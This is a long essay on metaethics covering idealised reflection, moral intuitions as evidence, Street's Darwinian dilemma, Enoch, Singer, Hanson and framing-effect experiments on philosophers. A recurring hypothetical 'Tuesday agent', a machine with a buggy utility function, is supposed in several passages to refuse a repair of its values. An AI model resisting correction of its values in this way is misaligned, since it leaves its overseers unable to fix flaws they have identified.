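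Full information seems the least controversial requirement of idealised reflection, but no human brain could hold that much, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. It can't explain why, except that the patterns are somewhat like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith himself would prefer a world of puppies playing on the grass. He would agree with the being if he went through the same changes, but he can't tell whether they would give him insight or turn him into something alien.

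He also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now considers the book brainwashing, but after reading it she would consider it a revelation. If full information includes the experience of reading the novel, altruism is a mistake for her. Anyone who wants to exclude that experience has to justify doing so.

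Even complete information wouldn't settle conflicts between a person's values. Carlsmith says Hume's followers should have expected this, since they hold that facts can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake. Requiring the person to be empathetic and calm can help settle these conflicts, but choosing such requirements involves further value judgements. For example, being calm may help someone divide an inheritance more fairly but make them slower to recognise an injustice than if they were angry.

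Letting people choose the procedure instead, by whatever way of reflecting they already favour, doesn't help if they favour different ways, and people can be as divided about how to reflect as about anything else. They can't resolve that disagreement by reflecting together, because they would first have to agree on how to reflect.

It is also unclear why people's views about reflection should outrank their other attitudes. A woman may want her colleague to suffer and also wish she didn't. Most of us would side with the wish, but if both attitudes are only desires, we need some further reason to give the wish priority. People can also favour bad methods of reflection. A sect member may sincerely believe that the best way to find out what matters is to avoid all books by outsiders.

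We can't reject this method by saying that the sect member wouldn't choose it if he had reflected properly, because that assumes we already know what proper reflection is. A test that requires a method to lead people to approve of it is too easy to pass. Someone who brainwashed a man into wanting only paperclips could also make him regard the treatment as enlightenment, so his approval would be no better as evidence than the Tuesday agent's approval of its own function.

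More checking doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose ten copies of a person spend a thousand years checking each step of her reasoning. She could still wonder whether a hundred copies would have found a mistake. A scientist can stop checking when greater accuracy isn't worth the extra work, because what she is estimating doesn't depend on when she stops. But on the idealising view, the procedure's final result determines what is valuable, so the stopping point needs its own justification.

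### The order of arguments

Reflection can also lead a person to different conclusions depending on the order in which they hear the same arguments. Suppose Irene gives a stranger's welfare w times the weight of her brother's, and w starts at 0.5. She can do 1 unit of good for her brother or 2 units for a stranger. To her, helping the stranger is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as helping her brother, so she can't decide.

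The argument from accident is that nobody chooses their family, so being related to someone is no better reason to help them than sharing their birthday. This supports raising w to 0.9. The argument from love is that part of loving people is putting them first, so someone who treated her brother almost like a stranger wouldn't love him. This supports lowering w to 0.1.

Like many people, Irene judges arguments partly by their conclusions. If a conclusion is too far from what she already cares about, she assumes the argument contains a mistake. Suppose she accepts an argument only if it recommends a weight within 0.5 of her current one, and that she then adopts the recommended weight.

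| | Accident first | Love first |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight after the first argument | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight the second argument recommends | 0.1 (she rejects it) | 0.9 (she rejects it) |
| Final weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of helping the stranger | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of helping her brother | 1 | 1 |

If Irene hears the argument about accident first, she helps the stranger, and if she hears the one about love first, she helps her brother. Going over the arguments again doesn't change her choice. Either way she has the same information and her final values are consistent. The Irene who helps the stranger will think the other gave in to sentiment, and the Irene who helps her brother will think the other talked herself out of loving him.

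Evidence about a coin doesn't cause this problem, because after nine heads and one tails, Laplace's rule gives Clara the same forecast for the next flip whatever order they came in. An ideal reflector could also try to make order irrelevant, for instance by judging both arguments from the starting weight of 0.5. Irene would then find both acceptable, and if she averaged 0.9 and 0.1, she would be back at 0.5 and still undecided. This differs from the result of either order, and she would need a reason to prefer the procedure that produced it.

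The example shows that order can matter but not how much it matters to real people, though it seems likely to matter sometimes. Carlsmith imagines someone who falls in love with a woman who admires the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, and starts reading Seneca. Marcello, a commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, suggested that even a person's mood when they hear an argument could affect whether they come to trust it.

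If either Irene can do b units of good for a stranger or 1 for her brother, she helps the stranger when w × b is greater than 1. With a weight of 0.9, that happens when b is more than about 1.1, and with a weight of 0.1, when b is more than 10. So the two Irenes disagree only when b is between about 1.1 and 10. Both would help a stranger who stood to gain twenty times as much as the brother, and both would help the brother if the gains were equal.

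Carlsmith thinks people may be able to tolerate this kind of indeterminacy. Hardly any plausible idealised version of a person would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting one's life to that would still be a mistake. Coherent extrapolated volition similarly relies on agreement. But agreement may be least common on the questions where people most want guidance, such as how much they owe to strangers.

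### What gives an idealised self authority

Even if every acceptable procedure led to the same idealised self, a person could ask why they should listen to it. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self. If he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

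Carlsmith therefore treats idealised selves as possible advisers, whom a person may follow or ignore. He thinks this makes the view closer to existentialism than to moral realism, because people partly create their values by choosing them. But it also weakens the idealising view's original attraction, which was that it allowed people to be mistaken about what to value. Carlsmith accepts that a choice that creates a value is, in a sense, infallible, so if his friend chose to side with Voldemort, it would be hard to say what mistake the friend had made.

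Lonnie's case is easier because Lonnie-Plus shares his wish to feel better and differs only in knowing how to achieve it. An idealised self with different final values could correct deeper flaws, but its advice would be harder to accept. If someone told the Tuesday agent that an improved version of it would count everyone equally and recommend the repair, the agent would still refuse, and would see no reason to call that version improved.

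### Which flaws reflection can remove

Reflection is best at correcting values that depend on a false belief. The charity founder excluded people born on a Tuesday because he thought they were cursed. If he learned that curses aren't real, he would presumably want to include them. But the machine he commissioned has no beliefs about curses, only the utility function that resulted from his belief, so the same information wouldn't change what it values.

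Reflection can also remove conflicts between values, but the person may resolve them in the wrong direction. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines someone who values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. She could stop valuing warmth, or value the motion of particles because that is what warmth is. Either response would make her values consistent, so a desire for consistency gives her no reason to prefer one. Arbital recommends the second, appealing to the unsorted intuitions she has while still confused. Similarly, a slaveholder who believes in fairness could make his values consistent by freeing his slaves or by deciding that fairness applies only to free people.

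A flaw is hardest to remove when it also affects how the person reflects. Yudkowsky considers someone who feels disgust at interracial marriage and treats that disgust as a moral intuition. He replies that no rule requires people to obey their intuitions, and that such a marriage doesn't hurt anyone if both partners consent. This is a good argument for someone who already cares about both partners' happiness and freedom. But Yudkowsky also thinks what counts as an argument is part of a person's moral standard.

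Suppose the slaveholder gives no weight to his slaves' welfare, feels no sympathy for them, and dismisses whatever they say about right and wrong. With full information, he would know exactly how much they suffer, but he wouldn't care. He could reflect indefinitely without finding anything to correct, much as Dan approved of his reversed rule by applying it. If he had loved even one of the slaves who raised him, reflection might lead him to ask why he didn't care about the others.

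An ideally rational agent with the Tuesday bug may have no false beliefs and no conflicting values. Under the idealising formula, its present values are therefore its true values, and it isn't mistaken to ignore people born on a Tuesday. Most of us would say it is mistaken, because the day someone was born has nothing to do with how much their welfare matters. The agent doesn't share that intuition, so the intuition can count against the agent's utility function only if the intuition is evidence of more than our own values.

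## What moral intuitions could be evidence of

Most people who hear about the Tuesday agent think at once that a person's birthday can't make their welfare worthless. They don't infer this from a theory, and many of them would struggle to prove it. When a moral claim seems true to someone in this direct way, philosophers call it a moral intuition. Intuitions seem like the obvious way to catch a flawed utility function, because people can recognize a monstrous result without knowing the correct function.

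But the flawed function may also produce the intuitions. Suppose the designers had given the Tuesday agent feelings that matched its function. Helping someone born on a Tuesday would seem pointless to it, and it would never find the bug by consulting its intuitions. People's intuitions could likewise fail to reveal flaws in some of their own values.

### Moral facts, values and psychology

Suppose Leila reads that a hospital gives worse care to patients born on a Tuesday, and this strikes her as wrong. A moral realist may take her intuition as evidence of a moral fact that holds regardless of what anyone thinks. Her intuition could also be evidence of her own values. She had never considered such a case before, and she may learn from her reaction how much she cares about equal treatment.

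Or it may be evidence only of her psychology. Many people hesitate to eat fudge in the shape of dog faeces, even when they know exactly what it is. Their reluctance tells us how disgust works. It doesn't show that there is anything wrong with the fudge, and few of them would say on reflection that avoiding it was one of their values. (Every intuition has a psychological cause, but so does every sight of a tree, so having such a cause doesn't make an intuition evidence of psychology alone.)

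These differences matter when someone uses an intuition to criticise another agent. If Leila's intuition is evidence of a moral fact, the Tuesday agent has missed that fact. If it is evidence of her values, it can help her find a bug in her own conduct, but the Tuesday agent has no reason to care about it.

### When an intuition supports a claim

An intuition supports a claim only if the intuition is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. Let C be the claim that birthdays make no moral difference, and let I be the fact that C seems true to Leila. Then

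P(C given I) = P(I given C) · P(C) / [P(I given C) · P(C) + P(I given not-C) · P(not-C)].

Suppose we start with P(C) = 0.5, and think Leila would have the intuition with probability 0.9 if C is true and 0.3 if it is false. Learning that she has it raises the probability of C to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If she would have it with probability 0.9 either way, the probability of C stays at 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. So a strong intuition that nearly everyone shares may still not be evidence for its content. The Tuesday agent's approval of its own function is an example.

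The 0.3 measures how strongly someone who doesn't know whether C is true should expect Leila's reaction, supposing that C is false. A basic moral truth presumably couldn't have been false, but this probability still makes sense, just as people sensibly assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, which couldn't have had a different truth value either.

Now her friend Tom reports the same intuition. If his intuition is independent of hers, it raises the probability of C from 0.75 to 0.9. Independence here means that once we know whether C is true, learning about Leila's intuition doesn't change how likely Tom's is. If Tom merely repeats Leila's view, the probability of C stays at 0.75. If there is an even chance that he is repeating her, he agrees with probability 0.95 when C is true and 0.65 when it is false, and the probability of C rises to about 0.81. Billions of people think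 that parents should look after their own children, but if they all think so for the same reason, their agreement is closer in strength to one person's report than to billions of independent ones.

The figures 0.9 and 0.3 are invented. We can get such figures for a barometer by recording its readings and whether it rained, but nobody has a record that matches intuitions with moral truths. Much of the philosophical debate about intuitions concerns where the figures could come from, or whether we need them.

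### Huemer on how things seem

In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), the American philosopher Michael Huemer defends phenomenal conservatism, the principle that if something seems true to you and you have no particular reason to doubt it, you have at least some justification for believing it. The principle covers perception and memory as well as ethics. If it seems to you that there is a table in front of you, that you had toast this morning, or that enjoyment is better than suffering, you may believe it until you have reason to doubt it.

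His main argument is that rejecting the principle is self-defeating. People who argue against trusting appearances rely on premises that seem true to them. If seeming true did not justify those premises, their conclusion would be unjustified too.

This is a good answer to someone who demands proof before trusting any intuition. It is less useful for finding bugs, because the principle applies equally to every agent. If it seems to the Tuesday agent that certain people don't matter, the agent has some justification for believing that. Huemer can point to reasons for doubt in many human cases. For example, a slaveholder profits from slavery, and the slaves tell him it is wrong. But an agent that has only met agents like itself may have no such reasons for doubt.

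The philosopher Peter Markie raised a related problem. In his example, a novice prospector wants gold so badly that a yellow pebble looks like gold to him. The pebble is gold, but he hasn't learned to recognise gold. It seems wrong for his wish to help justify his belief. An intuition that comes from a utility function looks uncomfortably similar, because whatever the agent already wanted would seem worthwhile to it.

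In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Huemer recommends discounting intuitions that probably come from culture, biology or emotion, and giving more weight to abstract, formal ones, such as the intuition that "better than" is transitive. Abstract, formal intuitions seem less likely to reflect someone's interests. But the Tuesday agent's ranking of outcomes is transitive, so the intuition about transitivity wouldn't expose its bug.

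### Rawls and reflective equilibrium

Michael Smith expected agreement to come from reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls begins with a person's considered judgements rather than all their intuitions. People make these judgements confidently and calmly, when they have the relevant information and don't stand to gain from the answer. Even considered judgements can conflict with one another or with the person's principles.

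Carlsmith gives three claims that show what such a conflict is like:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

Each of the three claims is plausible, but they can't all be true. The method doesn't determine which one to drop. Someone who is surest of the first and third will conclude they ought to give the money away, while someone who is surest of the first and second will look for a difference between the children. In wide reflective equilibrium, a version of the method that Rawls and Norman Daniels developed, people also consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and scientific findings about human beings.

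According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, this method can be criticised as morally conservative, since a person who tests judgements against other judgements may end up close to where they started. But the method can still challenge ordinary opinion, as the drowning child argument does by implying that most people in rich countries should change how they spend their money. It tends to preserve the judgements a person is most confident about, including any that are bugs.

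Consistency is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a hundred of Leila's judgements fit together because they all come from the same upbringing, we learn about the upbringing from their agreement, but perhaps little about whether any of them is true.

### Cummins on calibration

When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, a sceptic could wonder whether the telescope had produced them. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998), points out that one could check the telescope by aiming it at distant objects on earth, then walking over to look at them. Calibration of this kind requires access to the object without relying on the instrument.

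Cummins argues that philosophical intuitions can't be calibrated when calibration would be useful. To calibrate intuitions about justice, we would need another way of knowing what is just. If we had one, we could use it instead of the intuitions. He concludes that philosophical intuitions are useless as evidence.

Agreement between people is no substitute. Suppose two people answer a long list of yes-or-no moral questions, their errors are independent, and each is right with probability a. They will agree with probability

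a² + (1 − a)².

If two people agree on 82 per cent of the questions, their accuracy, a, could be 0.9. It could also be 0.1, because two people who are nearly always wrong will agree just as often. If their errors have a common source, they may agree on everything, however accurate they are.

Cummins's argument may also count against trusting the senses, since nobody can check the senses as a whole without using them. Huemer would add that we don't need to calibrate a source before trusting it. Still, the senses can check one another. A sailor who sees a rock through a telescope can later feel the ship hit it, whereas no similar event would show that a moral intuition about the Tuesday agent is mistaken.

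We can partly check whether moral intuitions are reliable by testing their consistency. If the same person judges the same case differently because of its wording, at least one of the answers is wrong, even if we can't tell which. Intuitions that pass such tests could still be consistently wrong.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A history of where intuitions come from might provide what calibration can't. If their source had nothing to do with moral truth, we should expect the same intuitions whether or not they were true. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists are in roughly this position. Her target is realism about value in general, which includes moral realism, and the argument has five steps:

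1. Natural selection has greatly influenced which evaluative judgements people make.
2. A realist must either deny or accept that this influence is related to the independent truths about value.
3. If there is no relation, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false, since only an enormous coincidence could have made them true.
4. If there is a relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
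5. So realism can't give a satisfactory account of how our judgements are related to the truth.

To support step 1, Street observes that people across cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should help those who have helped them. Hardly anyone thinks the reverse. Evolution explains this well, because creatures that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants.

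Street argues that selection acted on simple tendencies, such as an animal's felt pull towards feeding its young, rather than giving people finished moral opinions. These tendencies later influenced what people judged on reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that the situation called for killing another man's infants, and our considered morality would probably look different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on the broad outline being correct.

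### If evolution was blind to moral truth

For step 3, Street compares a realist who denies any relation to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but nobody should expect it to.

The natural reply is that people can correct for evolution's influence by reasoning. They have reasoned about morality for thousands of years and rejected many of the tendencies they inherited. Street accepts that reflection has had a large influence. But people have to rely on some evaluative judgements to assess others, and if evolution had distorted them all, the judgements they relied on would be distorted too. This makes the worry about reflective equilibrium more serious, because it gives a reason to think the starting judgements are bad.

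Scientists also test beliefs against other beliefs, but Street thinks we needn't suppose their starting beliefs were mostly wrong, since animals that misjudged the position of a fire or a predator tended to die.

### If evolution favoured moral truth

A realist who prefers the other option can say that people evolved to recognise reasons, as giraffes evolved long necks. Street calls this the tracking account. She compares it with an adaptive link account, on which evaluative judgements spread because they connected circumstances to useful responses. Pulling a hand away from a hot surface is a simple connection, and thinking you have a reason to return a favour is a more complicated one.

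Street thinks the adaptive link account is better in three ways, one of which is that it is simpler. It explains why parents who valued their children left more descendants without adding that children really are valuable. Another is that it is clearer. Noticing a predator helps an animal avoid being eaten, but an irreducible moral truth poses no such danger, so it isn't obvious how noticing one would help an animal survive.

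The adaptive link account also explains more. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than their own group. Many of us think this tendency is mistaken, so a realist can hardly say that it evolved because it tracked moral truth. The adaptive link account explains it easily, since our ancestors' relatives and likely helpers were usually in their own group. It also explains why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, since that judgement would not have helped our ancestors.

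Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account against the three main objections to it. Realists who identify moral facts with natural facts have the best chance of making the account work, because natural facts can affect survival. If goodness were partly a matter of health, for example, it would be easy to explain why people evolved to notice some of it. Street answers that these realists would still need to explain how people came to know that goodness consists in those natural facts and not others.

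If the adaptive link account fully explains the intuition that children's lives matter, we would be about as likely to have that intuition whether or not their lives matter, so by the Bayesian test it isn't evidence that they do. The argument seems weaker against Leila's intuition about birthdays. Selection may explain why she cares about patients at all, but it doesn't obviously explain why she objects to this kind of distinction between them, especially if they are strangers.

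### Where the argument leaves intuitions

Street concludes that realism is false, not that intuitions are worthless. On her view, living things began to value certain things because doing so helped them survive, and nothing was valuable before that. She holds, as in her defence of Indy, that truths about value depend on what we already value, specifically on which of our judgements would survive scrutiny in light of our other judgements. This would explain why our judgements are often true, and people could still be wrong about particular questions.

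On this view, Leila's intuition is good evidence of what her own values commit her to, but she can't use it to show that the Tuesday agent has made a mistake. Fixing the meaning of "right" by our present values, as Yudkowsky does, wouldn't help, because the agent could do the same with a word of its own. Street counts such views as antirealist.

Realists often appeal to pain because its badness seems hard to deny. Street replies that evolution would have led us to think pain bad in any case. If pain is by definition a sensation that creatures take as a reason to make it stop, then its badness depends partly on that attitude. A realist could accept this and deny only that the badness depends on anyone's considered judgement about pain.

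Berker (2014) grants that evolution may have profoundly shaped our normative judgements, but argues that for the most part this shows nothing about the ultimate grounds of normativity. Other realists reject the choice between coincidence and tracking. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's realism succeeds without a tracking relation and so avoids Street's formulation of the dilemma, but that it faces a different version of it.

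### Enoch's pre-established harmony

David Enoch, who raised the shmagent objection to Korsgaard, is a moral realist and takes Street's challenge seriously. He thinks that moral truths don't cause anything and that our beliefs don't create them, so any match between the truths and our beliefs needs an explanation. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), he looks for that explanation in a third factor connected to both.

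Two clocks can show the same time although neither drives the other, because one clockmaker set them both. For Enoch, the part of the clockmaker belongs to survival and reproduction, the "aims" of natural selection. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good, perhaps because it makes other good things possible.
2. Natural selection favoured creatures whose evaluative beliefs promoted survival.
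3. So our evaluative beliefs tend to favour something that is in fact good.
4. So they match the moral truths better than chance.

Enoch needs only a modest match between our moral beliefs and the moral truths, since people make many moral mistakes, and he thinks reasoning can improve a rough starting point. He admits it is somewhat lucky that selection favored something good. But that is one coincidence, rather than a separate one for every true moral belief.

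Critics object that the first premise is a moral claim. If people know that survival is good, they know it by the kind of judgement whose reliability is in question. The Tuesday agent could explain its own success in the same way. It could start from the premise that only the welfare of people born on other days matters, note that a programming mistake caused it to value that, and conclude that the mistake had luckily made it reliable. This reasoning would be valid, but it would give no evidence that the agent is reliable.

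In *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, Lutz reports two kinds of reply. Some realists look for explanations that don't beg the question, and others deny that begging the question is a fault here. The second reply has some force. To explain why eyesight is reliable, a biologist mentions cliffs and predators, which we know about partly by sight. If we couldn't assume anything about the subject matter, we couldn't explain why any faculty is reliable.

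But an explanation of eyesight could have shown that our eyes mislead us, and in some cases it does, as when physiologists explain an optical illusion. Enoch's explanation could hardly have shown that our moral beliefs are unreliable. If selection had favoured cruelty, cruelty might now seem good to us, and we would use the premise that it is good to explain why our moral beliefs were reliable. At best, the explanation shows that realism and evolution are compatible if our basic moral beliefs are true. It can't make those beliefs more probable for someone who doubts them. In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk (2017) similarly disputes Andrew Moon's argument that such replies can succeed under certain conditions.

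### Whether we need a connection to moral facts

Enoch's problem resembles an older one about mathematics. Numbers don't cause anything, so Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know about them. Hartry Field restated the question as one about reliability. He imagined someone whose beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are nearly all true, although nothing connects them to the village. We would want an explanation before accepting that the person's beliefs were so accurate.

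Lutz thinks that an unexplained match between our moral beliefs and the moral facts counts against a theory of what exists, but doesn't by itself show that we lack moral knowledge. To show that, he proposes the principle that a person knows something only if a suitable "because", which need not be causal, links the belief to the fact. He argues that moral facts outside the natural world can't meet this condition. A defender of such facts might answer that the same natural facts can both make an act wrong and cause us to think it wrong. For instance, a burn causes pain, which makes burning people wrong and also makes onlookers object. This gives the required link between intuition and moral fact, but only if pain does make an act wrong.

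Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) holds that normative claims often express truths independent of our minds and that we know many of them. The book prompted Clarke-Doane to doubt that moral knowledge is enough to settle what to do, and he suggests that it may not be necessary either. If he is right, the Tuesday agent could learn from Leila that birthdays don't matter and still refuse the repair.

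### Singer's selective debunking

Street's argument covers nearly all evaluative judgements, whereas Peter Singer uses evolution to discredit only some moral intuitions. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he discusses a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think it is right to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most think it is wrong to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although this would also kill one and save five.

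Singer draws on brain-imaging research by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who found that cases like the footbridge engage emotions more than cases like the side track. Singer suggests that because people could harm one another only at close range for most of human history, they evolved a strong aversion to pushing and hitting, but could not have evolved one to switching a track. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing is ancient or recent, so he discounts the aversion and keeps the judgement that five deaths are worse than one.

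Selim Berker criticised this argument in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) because it depends on the claim that physical closeness makes no moral difference, which no brain scan or evolutionary history can establish. People reach that moral judgement by thinking about cases. Someone who thought closeness did matter would be reassured to learn that the brain responds to it.

Berker seems right that we need moral intuitions to decide which influences on our judgements are irrelevant. The science can still be useful, because it may reveal that people are responding to something they hadn't noticed. If Leila learned that her judgements about patients varied with the patients' birthdays, she would have a good reason to distrust those judgements, though she would be relying on her intuition that birthdays don't matter.

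Selective debunking also has to spare the judgements Singer wants to keep, even though natural selection presumably helped to make us care about death and suffering. In a later paper, *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that concern for everyone's good is different, because selection would not have favoured helping distant strangers at one's own expense. They think people reach this principle by reason.

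An impartial intuition is evidence for impartiality only if it is more likely to appear when impartiality is true than when it is false. This doesn't follow from selection being unable to explain the intuition. The intuition might have a probability of only 0.1 if impartiality is false, but if it has the same probability when impartiality is true, a prior of 0.5 stays at 0.5. The argument also needs the claim that reason makes people more likely to find impartiality plausible when it is true.

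### Intuitions as noisy data

In *Minimal Morality*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes treating all moral intuitions as measurements with errors, rather than sorting them into good and bad. People who fit a curve to data choose a simpler curve when they expect more error. Moral intuitions vary between cultures, between individuals and with how a case is described, so Hanson expects a lot of error and recommends very simple moral principles.

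A small model shows why. Take the simple rule that a stranger's welfare has a weight of 1, the same as anyone else's, and suppose Leila's intuition gives it a weight of 0.4. Let τ² measure how far we expect the true weight to lie from the simple rule, and σ² how large we expect the error in her intuition to be (both are variances). On standard assumptions, the best estimate is

1 − 0.6 · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

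If σ² is a quarter of τ², the estimate is 0.52, fairly close to her intuition. If σ² is nine times τ², the estimate is 0.94, so we should nearly ignore the intuition and follow the rule.

Hanson derives his own simple rule from ordinary cases. It is fine to pick up a pencil you dropped if you want it back, and to scratch an itch if nobody minds. He sees a pattern in which outcomes are better when people get what they want, and this leads him to something close to economic efficiency. He thinks rules against lying and killing mostly fit this pattern, since lies usually harm their victims more than they benefit the liars.

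Commenters questioned whether picking up a pencil is a moral matter, and whether the cases support satisfying everybody's wants or only one's own. Hanson's approach also poses a problem for anyone looking for bugs in a utility function. He counts onlookers' disapproval as one more want, so if enough people strongly wanted the hospital to neglect patients born on a Tuesday, his rule could favour the neglect. His method would treat Leila's protest mostly as noise.

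Yudkowsky replied that we have enough moral data to support a more complicated theory. In the model, averaging nine independent intuitions would cut the error variance to a ninth. If σ² for each is nine times τ² and their average is 0.4, the estimate would move from 0.94 to 0.7. Yudkowsky also suggested comparing similar cases and requiring similar answers, as the law does when it treats people equally, without assuming that one short principle covers everything. Hanson's *Why health is not special* allows for this, since it says expecting more error favours simpler principles but need not lead us to one as simple as utilitarianism.

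The model depends on the assumption that errors scatter in different directions. If every scale in a shop adds two kilograms, neither weighing the flour on all of them nor drawing a simpler line through the readings will remove the error. Street's argument is about shared errors like this. The model also depends on the truth probably lying near a simple rule, which is a substantial assumption about morality.

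### Why an antirealist would fit a theory

Hanson's method makes sense if there is a moral truth for intuitions to measure. Carlsmith asks why an antirealist should use it. Scientists prefer simple curves because they expect them to predict better. If moral theorising is like drawing a map of a place that doesn't exist, it is unclear what a simpler map would be better at.

An antirealist could instead follow whatever seems reasonable in each case. This policy fits every intuition, so no theory could fit better. In the case of the drowning child and the suit, the antirealist could save the nearby child and also buy the suit, without explaining the difference between the two choices.

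Carlsmith isn't satisfied with two common reasons for doing systematic ethics. One is that some people like their values to be consistent. But if consistency is just one thing a person likes, they could presumably give some of it up for something else they like, such as a nice enough suit. The other reason is the threat of money pumps. He starts from the view that ethics is more a general way of deciding what to do than a way of finding something out.

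Which of these views someone holds changes how much weight they give an intuition. Some of Carlsmith's realist friends accept the Repugnant Conclusion, even in a version where the enormous population consists of slightly happy lizards. They find this outcome horrible but think it is better than utopia, and they treat their horror as a mistaken measurement of an independent moral truth. They tell him that if they became antirealists, they would choose utopia at once. They would then treat the horror as part of what they care about, with no independent truth for it to misrepresent.

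Carlsmith acknowledges that this freedom has a drawback. A slaveholder could also have said he would follow whatever seemed reasonable to him and leave the theories to others. An antirealist can condemn him, but if his values are as free of conflict as the ideally coherent Caligula's, her intuition that slavery is wrong is evidence only of her own values.

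## How reliable moral intuitions are in experiments

Although nobody can calibrate moral intuitions, psychologists can test whether they are consistent. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) illustrates this with an accent. If you think an act is wrong, you are committed to thinking it would still be wrong if someone described it in a Scottish accent, so a judgement that changed with the accent would reveal an error. Experimenters mostly vary the wording of a case or the order of several cases, and nearly everyone agrees that neither makes a moral difference.

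### A used car and a runaway trolley

In 1996, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron published an early study of how the order of cases affects moral judgments. Participants read about Nick, who is selling a 1984 Mazda with 40,000 miles on it. He knows that a third of the cars made that year break down at 50,000 miles. When the buyer, Kathy, asks which year had the defect, he lies and says 1983. Each participant read three versions, in which Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend, and rated how immoral Nick's behaviour was in each. Half began with the stranger and half with the friend.

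Among those who began with the stranger, 88 per cent rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with only 66 per cent of those who began with the friend.

Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill tested the effect of wording in the same year, using the runaway trolley case that Singer discusses. Participants were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley when the question described this as saving five people than when it described it as killing one. As Demaree-Cotton points out, all the participants knew that if the trolley was diverted, five people would live and one would die.

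### Whether philosophers do better

Most participants in such studies are not used to thinking about these cases, so trained philosophers might give steadier answers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls this argument the expertise defence.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this defence by giving professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one pair, someone either diverts the trolley (Switch) or pushes a person in front of it (Push). Other pairs compared harming someone with failing to help, or two careless acts that differed only in luck. Among all participants, 54 per cent of those who read Switch first rated Switch and Push as equally good or bad, compared with 70 per cent of those who read Push first. Across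 the three types of case, order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, describes a likely cause. People who read Push first usually condemn it, then condemn Switch too because it looks similar. Those who read Switch first usually accept it but still condemn Push.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. At the end of the questionnaire, they said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which in this context means that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine is a standard explanation of why Push might be worse than Switch. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62 per cent accepted it, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read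 Push first. When the order of the luck cases worked in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Some philosophers had apparently picked a principle to fit judgements that the order had influenced.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. A random half of the participants were asked to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. On the first trolley case, this half took a median of 98 seconds, twice as long as the others.

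Each participant rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, and the other was either Push or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person in front of the trolley. Switch had an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Push's average changed less, from 5.5 to 5.2.

Participants also answered a type of question that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. In one version, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them, while a riskier one has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. An ideally rational agent would rank the two programmes the same way under both descriptions, because the wording changes neither the outcomes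 nor their probabilities.

| Judgement | One version | Other version | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch are equally good or bad | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) | 21 |
| Drop and Switch are equally good or bad | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) | 24 |
| Philosophers choosing the risky programme | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") | 47 |
| Others choosing the risky programme | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") | 40 |

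Neither philosophical training nor being told to reflect detectably reduced any of these effects, although the study had a 95 per cent chance of detecting even a fairly small reduction. People who reflected were less likely to rate the two trolley cases equally, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much.

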